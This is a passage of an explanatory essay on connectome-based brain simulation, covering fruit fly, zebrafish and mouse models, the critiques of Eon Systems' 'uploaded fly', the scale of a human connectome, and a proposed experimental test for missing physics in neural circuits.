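Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. The voltage drifts back to rest over about τₘ = 20 milliseconds, and the input fades over about τₛ = 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, depending on whether its chemical messenger excites or inhibits. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then resets. These equations imply that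 about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

Shiu and colleagues chose only the 0.275 themselves and took all the other numbers from earlier research. According to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), Shiu's team set this value so that sugar would activate the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. The model was therefore fitted to produce that response, but the response still depended on the wiring. Sugar activated the motor neuron in all 100 runs with the real connection strengths, but in only one with shuffled strengths.

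The model's other results were predictions. For example, it predicted that activating a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis to weak sugar but would not stop it responding to strong sugar. Experiments with real flies confirmed both predictions, although some researchers had thought that these neurons attracted flies to food.

Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were correct. But 106 of them came from a single experiment, in which the researchers activated one type of neuron at a time and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types and was right about 10. It predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about 4. It was therefore right 95% of the time in this experiment, but a model that always predicted "no movement" would have been right 87% of the time. On the other 58 predictions,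 the model was right 84% of the time.

The failures have plausible biological explanations. Real neurons often fire without a stimulus, but the model's neurons are silent until something activates them. An inhibitory neuron can't quieten a neuron that is already silent, which may be why the model failed on inhibitory neurons called Phantom. It also failed on a neuron called Usnea. The researchers suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model lacks. When they disrupted, in Usnea alone, a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were switched off. The model also omits gap junctions, the shapes of neurons, and internal states such as hunger.

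Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the visual system that detects motion. The connectome supplied the wiring but left 734 parameters unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. The researchers set these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

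Researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. As a group, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to light or to darkness. They also correctly predicted that the neurons known as T4 and T5 detect motion and that the neurons feeding into them do not. Networks with the same wiring but random settings also predicted the responses to light and darkness well, but they predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. This suggests that the wiring largely accounts for the light and darkness result, while the motion result also required training. The trained versions had quite different settings, so knowing the wiring and the task isn't enough to determine how the real neurons work. The model has no neuromodulation, no gap junctions and no glia, the supporting cells that also influence neurons.

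### Flies in simulated bodies

In March 2026, Michael Andregg of the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that the company had copied a fly into a computer. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a system based on Shiu's brain model and a simulated body. In Shiu and colleagues' paper, 91% of predictions were also correct, but those predictions were mostly about which neurons affect feeding and grooming, and that model had no body.

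Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. In the video, the fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom off imaginary dust, and eats. The brain model affects these actions through a few neurons that carry commands to the body. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the fly's movements, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company describes the fly's visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

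Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues replied with a parody, *The digital sphinx* (2026), in which they connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They sent signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The creature walked very much like a fly. The trained network had learned to make the body walk using whatever signals it received. The worm's wiring couldn't have contained instructions for walking, since worms have no legs.

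In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network might also walk if it were connected to the fly's body the way Eon connected its model. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, partly agrees and says the fly is "not a full blown copy". Later demonstrations had similar problems. In September 2026, after the release of a connectome of the male fly, people posted videos of simulated flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement.

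Critics asked for a comparison with randomly connected networks, and Minnick and colleagues provided one in October 2026. They used a connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, kept Shiu's settings, and did not train the network. They put the network in a simulated body and counted how many of 32 odour sources behind walls it found.

| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
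|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired at random, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 18% |
| Without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about odours | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Recorded leg commands replayed with the senses switched off | 2% |

This is much better evidence that the wiring matters, but the connectome contributes less than the first row suggests. The experiment shows that the real wiring produces a strong attraction to odours, but a rule that the researchers wrote steers the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right. The network mainly supplies a number that represents how attractive the odour is. When the researchers removed the mushroom body and fixed this number at a suitable value by hand, the fly found every source in a simpler arena.

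### Fish and mice

Young zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can use a microscope to record activity across almost the whole brain, after adding a protein that glows when a neuron is active. The ZAPBench dataset covers more than 70,000 neurons in one fish, recorded for two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other sights. Immer and colleagues trained a network on most of the recordings from eight kinds of task, then tested it on the rest and on a ninth kind left out of training. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the network predicted the next moment of activity fairly well, but was less accurate further ahead. Training on two other fish as well didn't help.

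This network contains no synapses, and the recordings capture only about one image a second, far too slow to separate individual firings. Researchers are also mapping the connectome of the same fish. Once they finish, they can test whether its wiring explains the recorded activity.

Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in zebrafish brainstem circuits that keep the eyes still between movements. They then built a very simple model in which the strength of each connection depends on its number of synapses. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varies among neurons within each group, based on a comparison with recordings from 20 other fish. This suggests that some functions depend mostly on wiring, though others clearly do not.

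In mice, the best predictions of activity come from artificial neural networks trained on recordings of the visual cortex. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues described one trained on recordings from mice watching natural videos. After brief calibration, it could predict how neurons in other mice would respond, including to new types of image such as moving dots. It accounts for running and changes in pupil size, because these affect how neurons respond to the same video. But its artificial neurons don't correspond to cells in the mouse, and it doesn't represent hormones or the growth of new synapses.

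These trained networks are useful for predicting what neurons do, but they are weak evidence about whether simulating a brain would take new physics. A network trained on a mouse's neural activity could predict that activity correctly whether known or unknown physics produced it.

The largest simulations contain enormous numbers of model neurons but use little data about real ones. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Other groups have run networks close to the size of a human brain. These simulations show that computers can handle the calculations. But nobody has mapped the connections of a mouse's or a person's brain, so the builders had to generate most of the wiring from general rules.

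### The scale of a human brain

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fit in the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the latest graphics chips. Human neurons have more connections, so the real requirement would be higher, and moving data quickly between the chips would be difficult.

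Mapping the brain is much harder. To see every synapse, researchers preserve the brain, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The largest piece of human brain mapped this way is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and contains about 16,000 identified cells. People had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of those cells. Images of an entire human brain would take up more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, although new methods can compress such images by a factor of up to 128.

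The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030 and puts the budget for a human connectome at $100 billion.

But such a map would have the same gaps as the worm's. Electron microscopes reveal little about which receptors and ion channels a synapse contains, and recording neurons' activity can't easily fill the gaps. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to detect each firing. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future, because of physical limits on recording from living tissue. They therefore recommend learning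 how structure determines activity in small animals, then using that knowledge to predict activity from the structure of larger brains.

### When a simulation fails

A mismatch between a model and an animal usually points to biological detail missing from the model. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, note that even the best connection data leave a realistic network model with many possible settings. Most of these settings will produce the wrong activity, so a mismatch alone isn't evidence about the laws of physics.

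Minnick and colleagues show how to look for the cause of a simulation's failures. Before running any tests, they chose 15 pathways in the fly whose function was already known and wrote down what would count as success. Seven passed, though two of these, which control steering, are doubtful because the increase in leg activity that counted as success turns the simulated fly the wrong way. They then traced several of the other eight results to specific omissions from the simulation.

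| What went wrong | Likely cause | What happened after a change |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron that triggers escape didn't activate its jump muscle's motor neuron | The connectome leaves out gap junctions | An added electrical connection restored the signal |
| A steering neuron, DNa01, didn't work properly from both sides | It steers by reducing activity, and the model was silent | With background activity, it turned the simulated fly towards the correct side |
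| About two thirds of the mushroom body's main neurons responded to every odour, compared with 5–10% in real flies | One class of synapse was too strong | Reducing these synapses to 15% of their strength brought most responses into or near a realistic range |

The last change also repaired the simulated fly's learning. Before the change, punishment made the fly avoid an odour even if the odour was absent during training. Afterwards, it learned to avoid the odour only if the odour and the punishment came together, as a real fly does. No new physical law was needed to explain these failures.

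To find evidence of missing physics, researchers would need a test in which a simulation's errors couldn't easily be explained by missing biology. They could begin with a small circuit whose synapses, gap junctions, ion channels and neuropeptides can all be measured. The circuit should also be largely independent of the rest of the nervous system, so that unrecorded signals don't interfere. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests that the fly's brain contains largely independent circuits. In its model, activity breaks down into small groups of neurons that have little effect on the others, but this can only be confirmed by stimulating real neurons.

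Researchers would build the simulation from some of their measurements and keep the rest for testing. They would publish its predictions in advance, including predictions for kinds of stimulation they hadn't used before. Then they would compare its errors with the animal's own variation.

Suppose they stimulate one neuron with light 100 times, and a second neuron responds with 20 firings on average. The number varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 4, so the uncertainty in the average is

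4 / √100 = 0.4.

If the simulation predicts 20.3, the difference is within this uncertainty. If it predicts 22, the difference is five times the uncertainty and very unlikely to be due to chance. The simulation should also reproduce the standard deviation of 4, because a model that gave exactly 20 firings every time would match the average but not the probability of each count.

The prediction of 22 could still come from small errors in the measurements used to build the model. To check, the researchers would run the simulation thousands of times, varying the measured quantities within their margins of error each time. If the predictions ranged from 19 to 23, the researchers would need better measurements. If the predictions all fell between 21.7 and 22.3, the model would be missing something.

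At that point they would add more detail, down to individual molecules if necessary. If the error shrank as they did so, the missing ingredient was biological, or the circuit lacked scale separation at the level where they began. If the error remained, they could test the physics more directly. The voltage across a small patch of a neuron's membrane should obey

C dV/dt = I_in − (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + …),

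where C is the membrane's ability to store charge, I_in is the current flowing into the patch from the rest of the cell or from an electrode, and the other terms are the currents flowing out through each type of channel. The equation follows from the conservation of electric charge. If the measured currents didn't add up, the first explanation to try would be an unknown type of channel, which researchers could look for by using drugs or removing genes.

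Suppose they found none, and several laboratories measured the same discrepancy in different animals. The decisive test would then be to compare the channels in the working circuit with the same channels isolated in a dish, with the voltage, temperature and surrounding chemicals matched. If the channels behaved differently only inside the circuit, and no known molecule or field could explain it, that would be good evidence for new physics. We would also expect this result from the laws that Carroll and Parola describe, which take effect only when particles form something like a brain.

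Nobody has run such a test. The worm is probably the best candidate, since Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure how each of its neurons responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. If the simulation passed, that would be evidence against the idea that known physics can't account for living neurons in general. Penrose could accept the result, because he claims only that conscious understanding is beyond computation, and few people would expect a worm to have that.
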